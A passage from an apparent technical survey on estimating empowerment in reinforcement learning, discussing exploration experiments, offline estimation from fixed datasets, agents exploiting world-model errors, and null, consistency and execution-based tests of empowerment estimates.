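In Kobayashi's first experiment, with 50 random seeds, stronger selection by this score lowered the return on a pole-balancing task and raised it on a task of moving a point to a goal. Kobayashi attributes the difference to how useful exploration is in each task. The experiment measured task returns, so it can't show whether the selected actions had real influence or only large model errors.

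### Agents that stay where they started

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, ran agents that had no optimism about unknown states. The agents started in a corner room with a narrow exit and explored a grid with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. They could turn left, turn right or move forward, and their reward was one-step empowerment in the learned model.

The tabular agent, which stored counts of what each action had done in each state, stayed in its starting state for all 10,000 steps of its run, partly because of how its model handles missing data. Before any visits to a state, the model predicts that every action there leads to all states with equal probability, so the actions are indistinguishable and empowerment is 0. A single trial of one action makes its prediction sharp and clearly different from the predictions for the untried actions, which raises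 the estimate above 0.9 bits on a grid with at least 100 states. The starting state therefore soon scores far higher than any state the agent hasn't seen.

A perfect model might not have changed the result much. Wherever the dynamics are predictable, the three actions have different results, even at a wall, if moving forward leaves the agent in place. One-step empowerment is then $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits everywhere except on the ice, so the agent gains no empowerment by leaving. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from model error.

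The second agent used DreamerV3, which learns a compressed world model from images. To save computation, the researchers scored its actions under a uniform source instead of searching for the best source. Over a million steps, the agent explored the whole starting room but didn't get through the exit. In other grids, it settled into a safe area when the dynamics were deterministic and kept moving when obstacles moved at random.

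Mantiuk and colleagues also tested a reward for information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the model's predictions. The tabular agent with this reward discovered the most states but often slipped from the ice into the lava. The Dreamer agent became fixated on walls whose random movements it could never learn to predict. Adding information gain to empowerment gave the tabular agent more discoveries per death than either reward alone. The benefit was smaller for the Dreamer agent.

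### Choosing between optimism and pessimism

Optimism and pessimism fail in opposite ways. An optimistic agent tests its overestimates, which costs time and may be dangerous. A pessimistic agent avoids uncertain states, so it is safer but may never discover that an estimate was too low. Optimism makes sense when the agent can return safely and the model can learn from what it finds. If no new data will arrive, an optimistic score only increases the selection effect, and pessimism is the better default. (The next section covers methods that keep a policy near its data.)

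*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* contrasts RMAX with MOReL, which replaces highly uncertain transitions with transitions into an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave. The same replacement would make the empowerment estimate pessimistic without further changes, because an absorbing state has an empowerment of 0.

A more gradual approach subtracts a multiple of the estimated error from each score. The multiple must be large enough to offset selection. Suppose 500 well-known states have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, 500 poorly known ones have errors of 0.8 bits, and all have 1 bit of real empowerment:

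| Penalty | Best score, well-known states | Best score, poorly known states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 bits | 3.43 bits |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.20 bits | 2.63 bits |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.00 bits | 1.03 bits |

With a penalty of one standard deviation, the agent still goes to a poorly known state. A penalty of about three standard deviations removes the advantage of poorly known states, though more states require a larger one. A penalty this large also makes the agent pass over a poorly known state with 2 bits of real control, unless the error in that state's estimate happens to be positive.

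In practice, the size of the error is unknown, and researchers often estimate it from the disagreement between several models trained on the same data. For empowerment, a penalty based on this disagreement has to compare the models' predictions rather than their capacities. Suppose four models have each memorized a different wiring of the random panel. Each has a capacity of exactly 2 bits, so a penalty based on the spread between their capacities is 0, even though the models disagree completely about which lamp each button lights.

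One way to do so is to average the predictions before computing the capacity. As with the rotated wirings earlier, this gives 0 bits, while averaging the four separate capacities gives 2 bits. By convexity, the first value is never higher than the second, so the first can serve as a pessimistic score and the second as an optimistic one. A gap between them identifies a panel worth testing. A few presses would close the gap for a working panel with unknown wiring, and enough presses would close it for a random panel if the models can represent chance. However, if the models all make the same mistake, there is no gap, and the mistake can't be detected from either score.

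*Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes a wrong uncertainty estimate from an accurate one that the planner ignores. A larger uncertainty penalty helps in the second case, but it doesn't help when four models make the same error with high confidence.

### Direct evidence of exploitation

The evidence that agents exploit errors in empowerment estimates is suggestive but limited. In the clearest case, Ji and colleagues tested Zhao and colleagues' Gaussian-channel method in an arena where the Ant robot could kick a ball and empowerment depended only on the ball's position. The agents didn't consistently approach the ball. When they did kick it, they sent it into the corner, where walls limit its movement and empowerment should be low.

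We would expect this if the learned channel overstated control in the corner. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Ji and colleagues don't report the method's estimate there or measure the ball's real empowerment. A badly trained policy could also have kicked the ball into the corner for other reasons.

They saw a second failure in their own method when they defined empowerment over all 42 variables of the Ant environment and conditioned the decoder on the starting state. The decoder and the skills overfitted to tiny perturbations, so the information estimate was high but the behavior was not meaningful. A more flexible decoder also made training less stable, because it was overly sensitive and the policies adapted to it.

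Part of that high estimate may have been correct, because tiny differences in joint angles can reveal which skill the agent used in a nearly noiseless simulator. The failure therefore combines overfitting with a resolution that is too fine, and the reported results don't show how much each contributed. The outcomes also came from executed actions rather than a world model's predictions, so the agent was exploiting the decoder.

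In *Planning for Empowerment in Visual Environments*, Li maximized empowerment in rollouts that a world model predicted from camera images. A simulated four-legged robot learned many movements while lying upside down but showed less tendency to get onto its feet. The model may have overestimated the robot's empowerment in that position, or the robot may really have had many distinguishable movements there. Without a measurement of real control, both explanations are possible.

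More evidence comes from model-based reinforcement learning with rewards other than empowerment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces reports of policies that exploit uncertain regions of learned models back to at least 2018, and similar reports from robot simulation back to the 1990s. Exploitation isn't universal, though. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns for a two-link pendulum, using three random seeds and ten test episodes for each. The paper suggests that a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step limited the errors.

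Both remedies should also help an empowerment agent, but replanning corrects less for it than for an agent with a task reward. After each step, either agent observes its actual position, so errors in the route don't build up. An agent with a task reward also observes the reward it received, so wrong reward predictions show up in the data. An empowerment agent never observes its true empowerment, so it can stand in front of a dead panel, replan at every step from an accurate position, and still estimate its empowerment at 2 bits each time.

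## Estimating empowerment from a fixed dataset

An agent with only a fixed dataset can't correct its overestimates by testing them. Garg and colleagues addressed this case in October 2026 with what they describe as the first method for estimating empowerment from unlabeled recordings alone.

Garg and colleagues use datasets in which each entry consists of a state, an action and the next state, and the policy that produced them is unknown. An online agent chooses a skill, follows it, and checks whether the skill can be inferred from the outcome. A recording may show a robot walking left, but not whether it was following a skill called "left". Garg and colleagues therefore predict the outcomes of skills that have never been executed.

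### Predicting where a skill would lead

The outcome is again the state at a random later time. With the discount factor of 0.99 that the researchers used, this is on average 99 steps ahead. For a skill $z$, the distribution of this state satisfies

$$p^z(s_+ \mid s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, p^z(s_+ \mid s') + (1-\gamma)\,[\,s_+ = s\,]$$

where the square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not.

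The outcome $s_+$ is the current state with probability $1-\gamma$. Otherwise, it is drawn from $p^z(s_+ \mid s')$, the distribution of outcomes from the next state $s'$, averaged over the actions the skill would take there. The dataset contains $s'$. A network can therefore learn the distribution by making its prediction at one state agree with its prediction at the next. This is called temporal-difference learning.

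For example, an agent in a corridor of three cells has two skills, "always left" and "always right", and the discount factor is 0.5. If the agent walks into a wall, it stays where it is. Six recorded steps, one for each cell and direction, are enough to learn both skills, even if they come from six different episodes. From the left end, "always right" gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for the three cells, while "always left" keeps the agent in place. The two skills carry 0.31 bits there and 0.5 bits in the middle, because from the middle they lead in opposite directions.

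In continuous worlds, neural networks replace the table of probabilities. One network, $Q$, predicts the outcome of a skill after a given first action, and another, $V$, predicts it from the state alone. During training, the researchers pair each transition with a random recorded state as the possible outcome $s_+$. This random state almost never equals the current state, so the term with $1-\gamma$ would hardly ever appear. They therefore add a second loss in which $s_+$ is always the current state.

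Both networks express probability as distance in a learned code of 256 numbers:

$$\log V^z(s_+ \mid s) = -\tfrac{1}{256}\,\lVert \phi(s,z)-\psi(s_+)\rVert^2$$

where $\psi(s_+)$ is the code of the later state and $\phi(s,z)$ is the center of the skill's future. Each skill's future is thus a round Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 11.3 in every direction, which makes sampling easy.

But the samples may bear little resemblance to real states. In 256 dimensions, a typical sample from this Gaussian lies about 181 units from its center. By the formula, any state that makes up at least a millionth of the skill's future lies within 60 units. The final estimate therefore mostly measures the distance between the skills' centers relative to a width that the researchers fixed in advance.

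This may explain a result from Garg and colleagues, who add noise to the skills' actions. In theory, the noise sets the resolution, but the average estimate hardly changed when they varied the noise's standard deviation from 0.0001 to 0.1 on a maze dataset. They describe this as robustness. It also suggests that the fixed width, or the smoothness of the networks, determines which outcomes count as different.

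### Training skills that nobody executes

The networks train together with a policy for 50 skills. At each update, the program considers changing one skill's action in one state while every skill otherwise behaves as before. It then adjusts the policy towards actions that make the predicted futures easier to tell apart. After training, the estimate for a state is the average of

$$\log \frac{V^z(\psi \mid s)}{\frac{1}{50}\sum_{z'} V^{z'}(\psi \mid s)}$$

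over all skills and over codes $\psi$ sampled from each skill's Gaussian. With exact distributions, this would be the effective empowerment of the trained skills, and so a lower bound on the potential empowerment. Three learned parts can spoil it:

| Learned part | Possible error | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome networks | Wrong predictions for actions missing from the data | Too high or too low |
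| Code and its Gaussians | One peak for scattered futures, and a fixed width | Too high or too low |
| Skills | Incomplete training, or too little freedom to differ | Usually too low |

Missing actions are the most serious problem, because the recursion can join recorded steps in new ways but can't be used to learn what an unrecorded action does. At the next state $s'$, a skill may choose an action that the dataset doesn't include for that state, and the network then trains on its own guess. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) found that existing methods for learning many tasks from poor data overestimate the value of such actions. An error that affects all skills equally does little harm to an empowerment estimate. But the policy is trained to make the skills' futures differ, so it tends to choose actions whose errors differ from skill to skill.

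### The behavioral constraint

To limit this, Garg and colleagues subtract a penalty from the policy's objective:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert a-\mu(s,z)\rVert^2$$

Here $a$ is the recorded action, $\mu(s,z)$ is the skill's mean action, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the constraint. The constraint pulls all 50 skills toward the same recorded actions, so a very strong constraint gives every skill the same action, and the outcome then carries no information about the skill. If the recordings at a state contain both −1 and +1, that common action is 0, which may not appear in the data.

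The corridor shows what happens when recordings lack variety. Suppose the only recorded steps from the middle cell go right, and the constraint holds skills strictly to recorded actions. "Always left" must then step right in the middle as well:

| Cell | Information with all steps recorded | Information without "left" in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Left end | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Middle | 0.50 bits | 0.02 bits |
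| Right end | 0.31 bits | 0.19 bits |

The estimate is now lowest exactly where real control is highest.

The same pattern appeared in AntSoccer, where a simulated four-legged robot can kick a ball around an arena. The data came from *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark for learning to reach goals from fixed datasets. Its "stitch" dataset for AntSoccer contains only short segments, and those near the ball mostly show the robot dribbling. With $\alpha = 0.001$, estimated empowerment peaked tightly around the ball. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it was low exactly at the ball, because every skill dribbled there and none walked away. The "navigate" dataset contains more kinds of behavior near the ball, and a much wider range of $\alpha$ worked.

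A rough calculation makes this threshold plausible. The robot has eight motors with commands between −1 and 1. A skill whose commands all differ by 1 from the recorded ones pays a penalty of $4\alpha$, which is 0.04 nats at the stronger setting and 0.004 at the weaker one. If two of the 50 skills are duplicates, giving one of them an outcome of its own adds $\frac{2}{50}\ln 2$, or 0.028 nats. The stronger penalty outweighs this gain, and the weaker one doesn't. (A single action rarely makes a skill fully distinct, so the real gain per action is usually smaller.)

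Garg and colleagues report that the usable range of $\alpha$ spans about one order of magnitude in every environment, but their published sweep shows only the upper end of this range. The average estimate was roughly flat at 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003, and collapsed at 0.01. No setting was weak enough to fail visibly. Such a failure might be hard to see in the average because skills that exploit unrecorded actions would raise the estimate. Choosing the $\alpha$ with the highest estimate could therefore favor a constraint that is too weak.

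On AntSoccer, a person can choose $\alpha$ by checking whether the map peaks at the ball. On an unfamiliar dataset, they may not know where the map should peak, and trying out the resulting policy requires the interaction that the method is supposed to avoid. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work on researchers who tune supposedly offline methods with unreported online trials. Tuning from data alone is possible to some extent. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an offline score correlated strongly and significantly with true performance on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. But that score predicts task performance, and it is unclear what score could be used to tune empowerment estimates.

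The constraint could also apply to states instead of actions. *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints* (Vlastelica, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) limits how far the distribution of states that each skill visits may diverge from an expert's. Skills can then take different actions in the same state, as long as the states they visit stay close to the expert's. Skills trained on recordings from a four-legged robot transferred well to the real machine. A limit on states would let "always left" step left in the middle of the corridor, but the model's prediction of where that step leads would still be a guess.

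### Four baselines and what they measured

Garg and colleagues compared their maps with those of four online estimators that they adapted to fixed data. The comparison used a maze for the four-legged robot, called AntMaze, and AntSoccer with the ball away from the center:

| Estimator | Input to the channel | Ceiling | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' method | 50 trained skills | 3.91 nats | Peaks at the maze's junctions and around the ball |
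| DADS-based | 15 labels inferred from outcomes | 2.71 nats | At its ceiling almost everywhere |
| Donsker-Varadhan | Recorded actions | None | Virtually unbounded |
| Contrastive features | Recorded actions | None | Noisy, but with the coarse trends |
| Contrastive, with cloned actions | Recorded actions | 2.08 nats | Failed |

The DADS-based estimator scores high because of how it assigns labels. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019) introduced the original method, in which the agent draws a skill, acts on it, and scores the resulting transition. The offline variant has no policy and takes no actions as input. One network takes a starting state and a recorded later state and assigns one of 15 labels, and another predicts the later state from the label. Training rewards labels that make this prediction easy.

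Such labels describe how outcomes cluster, whether or not the agent can cause them. On the random panel, the variant could assign a different label to each lamp. The label would then predict the lamp perfectly and score 2 bits, even though the buttons have no effect. Continuous outcomes are even easier to divide, since any spread of future positions can be split into 15 regions of equal probability. The score is then $\ln 15$ almost everywhere, as in the map.

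Training policies on recorded results can also confuse luck with control. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) points out that a trajectory may reach its goal through randomness that the agent can't influence, so copying its actions may not reach it again. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by separating what the actions control from what happens at random in the environment, but the DADS variant has no comparable mechanism.

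The other three baselines measure how much information a single recorded action gives about a state some 100 steps later. The contrastive-features version trains one critic that takes the state and action as input and another that takes only the state, then computes the difference between their scores. If the state alone narrows the possible future states to a hundredth of those recorded, both scores are around 4.6 nats. One motor command out of a hundred may change the score by a few hundredths of a nat, so small errors in either critic can exceed the difference being measured. This would explain a noisy map that still shows the coarse trends.

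For the two remaining baselines, Garg and colleagues trained one generative model to imitate the recorded actions and another to predict futures. The Donsker-Varadhan critic learns from real pairs in the dataset and shuffled pairs from these models. They attribute its extreme values to the bound's known high variance, which is likely to matter with only seven shuffled pairs per training example. Another weakness is that a critic can raise its score without limit by recognizing which futures a model generated, regardless of the action.

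The version with cloned actions allows a similar shortcut. Its critic has to pick the recorded action out of eight candidates, seven of which come from the imitation model. It can do this by learning to spot imitations instead of learning what actions do. That doesn't help when it later scores a state, because all the candidates are then imitations. The paper doesn't explain the failure, so this shortcut is only a possible cause. The ceiling of $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats, is an unlikely cause, since a single action probably carries far less information than that.

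These three baselines would produce different maps even if they worked perfectly. They don't search for the best skills or actions, so a state where the recorded robot always did the same thing gets a score of 0, however many options the robot had there. The comparison shows that the adapted estimators don't recover potential empowerment from such data, but not how well each one estimates its own target.

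### Maps judged by eye

True empowerment over all policies is intractable to compute in these continuous environments, so Garg and colleagues judged the maps by intuition. In AntMaze, estimated empowerment was highest at two junctions and low in dead ends and corners. In AntSoccer, it peaked around the ball, even when the ball was in a corner. Along a recorded AntSoccer trajectory, it rose as the robot approached the ball and dropped when the robot kicked it.

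However, more than one map of empowerment can seem intuitively right. In a task with a robot arm, the estimate rose as the gripper took hold of a block and fell while the arm carried it through the air. The researchers attribute the fall to the gripper having to stay closed, which leaves the arm less freedom. A rise would have been just as easy to explain, because an arm holding a block can put it in different places.

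In AntSoccer, high empowerment seems plausible both at the center of the arena and at the ball. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues trained an agent to seek empowerment over all 42 state variables, including the ball's position, and it went to the center. It went to the ball only when they measured empowerment over the ball's position alone. Garg and colleagues' method encodes the whole state, yet its empowerment map peaks at the ball. The two methods also differ in their codes and skills, so intuition isn't enough to tell which result is closer to the true capacity.

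The correct empowerment map also depends on the horizon. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues mapped empowerment in a small grid of two rooms joined by a door. With a discount factor of 0.5, empowerment was high at the door and in the middle of each room, while with 0.95 it was high around the door. Small worlds like this one let researchers compare estimates with a known answer. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) introduced a contrastive method and checked its estimates against direct calculation in grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Garg and colleagues, who adapted this method as a baseline, report no such check.

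### The teleporter

One environment tests whether the estimator counts random outcomes as control. A point moves through a maze with teleporters that send it to a random exit, and one walled-off pocket can be entered only by teleporter and never left. Estimated empowerment fell sharply at each teleporter entrance. The DADS variant could have treated the exits as separate skills, but Garg and colleagues' method ties each prediction to a skill's own actions, and no action influences which exit the point reaches.

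The direction of this result is right, but the drop may be too large. The agent loses control for only one step, while the estimate covers about 100. Suppose a teleporter leads at random to one of two junctions, each with eight separate places within reach. A skill's actions can depend on where the agent lands, so skill 3 can mean "go to the third place from this junction". With eight such skills, empowerment at the entrance is still nearly 3 bits, almost as much as at either junction.

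The true value at the maze's entrances should be somewhat lower than at a typical exit, because the pocket is one of the possible destinations. A collapse in the estimate could also come from the model, which represents each skill's future with a single Gaussian. One peak may not fit a future scattered over several exits, and the learned simulators in the four-room experiment may have failed to capture some of the agent's real control for this reason.

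### Gains in online exploration

Garg and colleagues also froze the estimator and used it to guide agents that could act again. These agents received a reward only when they reached a goal, and half of each training batch came from the fixed dataset. The researchers trained a network to predict the highest empowerment estimate anywhere along a trajectory and gave the policy a bonus for that prediction. An agent could then pass through a high-scoring state, such as a junction, without losing the bonus when it moved on, whereas adding empowerment directly to the reward could have kept it there. The bonus shrank to zero by halfway through training.

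Compared with the same agent without a bonus, it improved results in five of nine combinations of task and dataset, with five random seeds each:

| Task | Better with the bonus | About the same |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | Both datasets | – |
| AntMaze | "Navigate" and "stitch" | "Explore", made of near-random movement |
| Maze with teleporters | "Stitch" | "Navigate" |
| AntSoccer | – | Both datasets |

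The bonus also helped on the cube, AntMaze and teleporter tasks when combined with random network distillation, the novelty bonus from the earlier Atari comparison. AntSoccer showed no gain over the plain agent, although its map was among the most convincing.

These gains are weak evidence that the values in nats are accurate. The researchers subtracted the average estimate before training the bonus. By design, this doesn't change the policy, so a constant error has no effect. They also tried three bonus weights on each task and dataset and reported the best result, which compensates for errors of scale and gives the bonus three chances to do well, while the plain agent had only one. Random network distillation also had three, so that comparison is more even.

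Even the ranking of states is tested only weakly, because a bonus that marked junctions and the area around the cube might have helped as much. The highest estimate along a trajectory of up to 1,000 steps is also prone to the selection effect, and new experience never corrects the estimate because the estimator stays frozen. Garg and colleagues did not report giving the agents bonuses from the four baseline estimators, a comparison that would have shown whether agents with a better map explore better.

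## Testing whether the estimate tracks real control

An empowerment map can look right and still include control that exists only in the model. Several tests can find such errors. The easiest use data the agent already has, and the most informative one requires running the agent's skills in the real environment.

### Null tests

A null test removes all control and checks that the estimate falls to zero. The simplest version leaves the agent only one action. The channel then has only one possible message, so any result other than 0 points to a bug. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, ran this test in a small simulated world whose state kept changing on its own. Empowerment was correctly 0 bits at horizons of one, two and three steps, since the agent had no choice of actions with which to influence those changes.

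Shuffling the recorded actions is a more demanding test. The program reassigns the actions at random among the recorded transitions, retrains the world model and the estimator, and recomputes the estimate. Any value above zero then comes from chance variation rather than control. On the random panel with 25 presses per button, the plug-in estimate under a uniform source averages 0.065 bits across shuffles and exceeds 0.12 bits in about one shuffle in twenty. An estimate of 0.1 bits from the original data would therefore be no evidence of control.

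The program should shuffle actions only among transitions that start in the same or similar states. Suppose an agent always presses button 1 in one room and button 2 in another, and neither button does anything. The button still predicts the room, so an estimator that ignores the starting state gives an estimate of 1 bit. Shuffling within each room leaves the estimate at 1 bit, which exposes the mistake, whereas shuffling across both rooms removes the false bit and hides the mistake.

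A third version disconnects the actions physically, for example by switching off a robot's motors. Retraining the model on data from the disconnected robot tests whether it can learn that control is absent. Without retraining, the test shows whether the model predicts control wherever things look familiar. A model trained only on working panels fails the test without retraining, because it assigns 2 bits of empowerment to a dead panel that looks identical.

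The tests must include random outcomes as well as dead panels, whose outcomes never vary. An estimator that merely labels clusters of outcomes correctly gives a dead panel 0 bits but wrongly gives the random panel 2. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) describes a suitable environment, built for another purpose. One of its four rooms moves the agent to a random neighboring cell whatever the agent does. One-step empowerment in that room is 0, although the agent's position keeps changing. Over several steps, the true value near the door can be above 0, because the agent may be moved out of the room by chance while it still has actions left.

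Null tests can't detect hidden control, since a program that always returns 0 passes all of them. Each null test therefore needs a counterpart with known control, such as a working panel that must score 2 bits.

Shuffling tests can also miss an outside cause that the program mistakes for an action. In a second experiment by Tsiokos, an external schedule set the next state and the agent's actions had no effect. The empowerment estimate was 0 bits with the correct model, but 1 bit with a model that treated the schedule as the agent's action. Shuffling doesn't reveal this error because the schedule does determine the next state. Recorded data can introduce the same error. If a lamp follows a timer and the agent happened to press its button in time with it, the button will appear to control the lamp. Pressing the button at random times would show that it does nothing.

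### Consistency tests

Song and Ermon proposed three checks for mutual-information estimators that don't require knowing the right answer:

1. **Independence.** If two variables are independent, the estimate must be 0.
2. **Data processing.** Processing a variable must not raise the estimate, and placing a processed copy beside the original must not change it.
3. **Additivity.** Two independent copies of the same problem must give twice the estimate.

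For empowerment, the first check is the shuffling test. The second is to attach random numbers to each outcome or rescale the outcome, neither of which should change the estimate. The Gaussian-channel method with fixed noise fails this check because stretching its code tenfold raised the estimate from 0.5 to 3.33 bits in the earlier example. The third is to join pairs of independent transitions from the same state, so that each pair counts as one double action with one double outcome. The capacities of independent channels add, so two working panels operated together must give 4 bits.

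Song and Ermon ran their tests on handwritten digits and small color photographs. One variable was an image and the other was the top part of the same image. For data processing, they added a second copy of the image and a more heavily cropped copy of its top part. For additivity, they joined two unrelated images. None of the four estimators passed everything:

| Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
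|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Donsker-Varadhan | Passed | Failed on digits | Failed |
| SMILE | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Separate generative models | Failed | Failed on photographs | Passed |

The three critic-based estimators failed the additivity test except when the visible part of the image was very small. When more of the image was visible, they gave about the same estimate for two images as for one. The ceiling of InfoNCE can produce this result even with a perfect critic. With eight candidates, the average InfoNCE estimate is 2.59 bits for a panel with 16 buttons and 2.97 bits for two such panels together, so the ratio is 1.15 instead of 2. An agent using this estimate would assign little value to a second panel.

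Song and Ermon conclude that methods which maximize these estimators may succeed for reasons that have little to do with mutual information.

An estimator can pass all three tests and still be wrong. One that always returns 1.5 times the true value passes, because its estimate is still zero when the true value is zero and still doubles when the true value doubles. The tests also can't detect errors in the world model. If the model predicts that a dead panel works, an exact calculation gives 2 bits for one panel, 4 bits for two, and the same values after rescaling.

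### Small worlds with a known answer

Errors in scale and in the world model both show up in worlds small enough to calculate empowerment exactly. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that counting the outcomes is enough if there is no noise, and the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm covers the other cases. The test should run the whole procedure, including learning the world model from data, and compare the estimate with the exact value in every state.

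Different worlds expose different errors, and several earlier examples can serve as test cases:

| World | Exact value | Error that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result | 1 bit | Using a uniform source instead of the best one |
| Corner of a grid, five steps | 4.39 bits | Smoothing away the walls |
| A step left or right, then a random move to one of two distant rooms | 1 bit | Predicting one broad peak instead of several narrow ones |

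Tsiokos provides a test for chained predictions. An agent moves left or right around a ring, and in one version of the world the size of a move depends on a phase that alternates at every step. Median empowerment over one step was 1.05 bits with or without the phase. Over two steps, it was 1.66 bits with the phase and 1.12 bits without. So a model that loses track of the phase between steps could look correct over one step and fail over two. Tsiokos also varied how often the agent slips, and the exact two-step median rose from 0.73 to 1.00 to 1.34 bits as slips became rarer. An estimator should reproduce the size of those differences as well as the order.

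Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, tested an estimator for agents that read text and write their next action. The estimator takes the score of a critic that sees the action and subtracts the score of one that doesn't. They tested it in two small worlds, a 5 × 5 grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four disks, which has 81 configurations. Across states, the rank correlation between the estimates and directly calculated empowerment was between 0.80 and 0.94.

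The estimates ranked states well, but their values were imprecise. The typical error was 0.056 bits in the grid, where the direct calculation averaged 0.134 bits, and 0.158 bits in the puzzle, where it averaged 0.295 bits. The direct calculation was also inexact because it used frequencies counted in recorded trajectories, which tend to overstate information when data is scarce.

The researchers then rephrased the observations so that many different sentences described the same state. Counting every sentence as a new state gave typical errors of 0.302 bits in the grid and 0.438 in the puzzle, while their method's errors stayed at 0.048 and 0.127. But an appendix gives the method's average on the rephrased puzzle as 0.025 bits, against a direct value of 0.295. An average gap of 0.27 bits is impossible with a typical error of 0.127 over the same states, so the two results must use different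 data or weights, or one of them is wrong. The evidence that the method is robust to rephrasing is clearer in the grid than in the puzzle.

Test data can look complex and still have a known answer. In *Beyond Normal*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) observe that researchers usually test estimators on normal distributions, and they construct a more varied set with known mutual information, including distributions with long tails. Foresti and colleagues use the fact that reversible transformations of each variable leave mutual information unchanged. One can likewise draw the lamps of a panel as a detailed picture. The capacity is still 2 bits as long as the picture shows which lamp is lit, and the test now covers the image encoder too.

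An estimator that works in a small world may still fail in a large one, because a model can learn 81 configurations thoroughly, but its training data will never include most possible camera images. Leaving one room out of the training data makes the test more realistic. The exact empowerment in that room is still known, so comparing the estimate with it shows how the estimator behaves where it has no data.

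### Decoding executed outcomes

To test an estimate in the environment that matters, the agent has to act there. The test has four steps:

1. Return the agent to the state in question and draw one of its $N$ skills at random, each with equal probability.
2. Run the skill in the real environment and record the outcome.
3. Repeat this many times, and train a decoder on some of the runs.
4. Freeze the decoder and score it on the remaining runs by the average of $\log_2 q(z \mid s,s') + \log_2 N$, where $z$ is the skill that the agent used.

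The random order matters because the decoder could otherwise identify the skill from the battery level, for example if the agent ran all trials of skill 1 in the morning and all trials of skill 2 in the afternoon.

The expected score can't exceed the agent's real empowerment over these skills. The test meets the conditions of the Barber-Agakov bound because it scores a frozen decoder on new, real outcomes and draws the skills with the probabilities in the formula. If a world model chose the skills, its errors can lower the score by making the skills useless, but they can't push the expected score above the bound, because the model doesn't supply any of the outcomes in the average.

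Suppose a model predicts that 16 skills lead to 16 different outcomes, so the imagined empowerment is 4 bits. In reality, the decoder names the right skill in half of the runs. Fano's inequality converts this success rate into a lower bound on the information. If the decoder is wrong with probability $e$, then

$$I(Z;S' \mid s) \ge \log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1)$$

The last two terms are the most uncertainty about the skill that can remain once the decoder has made its guess, by the same reasoning as in the continuity bound for model error. With 16 skills and $e = 0.5$, the bound is

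$$4 - 1 - 0.5\log_2 15 \approx 1.05\ \text{bits}$$

The guarantee is about a quarter of the imagined value.

Fano's inequality gives the same result as the Barber-Agakov bound for a decoder that assigns a probability of 0.5 to its guess and 1/30 to each other skill. Fano's inequality is useful when the original decoder is overconfident. If that decoder gave every guess a probability of 0.99, the Barber-Agakov bound would be −1.28 bits, but Fano's inequality would still give a lower bound of 1.05 bits.

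The true information may be much higher than the guarantee. Suppose the 16 skills form eight pairs, and each pair has its own outcome, which both skills produce. The best decoder identifies the right skill only half the time, but the outcome always identifies the pair, so it carries 3 bits about the skill. A decoder that gives each member of the pair a probability of one half would recover all 3 bits.

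The same example shows how capacity differs from reliability. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that capacity describes what a sender can achieve over many uses of a channel. The number of bits alone doesn't show how often a single attempt will succeed, which may matter more to an agent that gets only one.

The measured success rate is also only an estimate. After 80 successes in 160 runs, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is at least about 0.43, which guarantees 0.8 bits. With 800 successes in 1,600 runs, the guarantee rises to 0.97 bits.

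### What a gap between imagined and executed values means

If the empowerment estimate falls from 4 bits when the actions are imagined to 1.05 bits when they are executed, this suggests that the model separates outcomes that are the same in the world, but there are two other possible explanations.

The decoder may be weak because it had too few executed runs to learn from, or because it learned from imagined outcomes that are slightly displaced. If the model places every outcome one cell too far east, a decoder trained on its predictions will misidentify the skills when tested on real outcomes. The real outcomes would still distinguish all 16 skills, so the capacity computed from the model would be correct.

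The skills may also be poor. A robot may fall over when it runs a skill that worked in the model, even though better skills would give it plenty of control from the same state. The imagined value is then wrong for these skills but may be right for the state.

Two further experiments help to separate these causes:

| Cause of the gap | After training a new decoder on more executed runs | After also training the skills in the real environment |
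|---|---|---|
| The model invents distinctions | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| The decoder is weak | Gap closes | Gap stays closed |
| The skills are poor | Gap remains | Gap narrows |

If the gap remains after both experiments, model error is the most plausible explanation, but it isn't certain because either round of training may have failed. Execution gives only lower bounds on control, which can't prove that control is absent.

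Executed outcomes can prove that a model underestimates control. If the model's capacity is 1 bit but executed outcomes guarantee at least 2 bits, the model's value is too low. Skills trained inside the model will rarely produce this result, because their training doesn't favor options that are missing from the model. Finding the missing control also requires trying other actions, such as random ones.

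A test that executes the actions will also register tiny, useless differences between joint angles as control. The researcher therefore has to decide, before running it, how large a difference must be to count.

### Skills as probes in *Scaling Empowered Agents*

Ji and colleagues' method, Skills Estimate Empowerment, executes skills during training. It is the two-policy system described earlier, which has no learned world model. In the continuous tasks, the first policy moves the agent for 100 steps, and then a randomly drawn skill runs for 300. A classifier learns to identify the skill from the state where it began and a randomly chosen later state. The first policy's reward is the expected classifier score, averaged over eight random skills.

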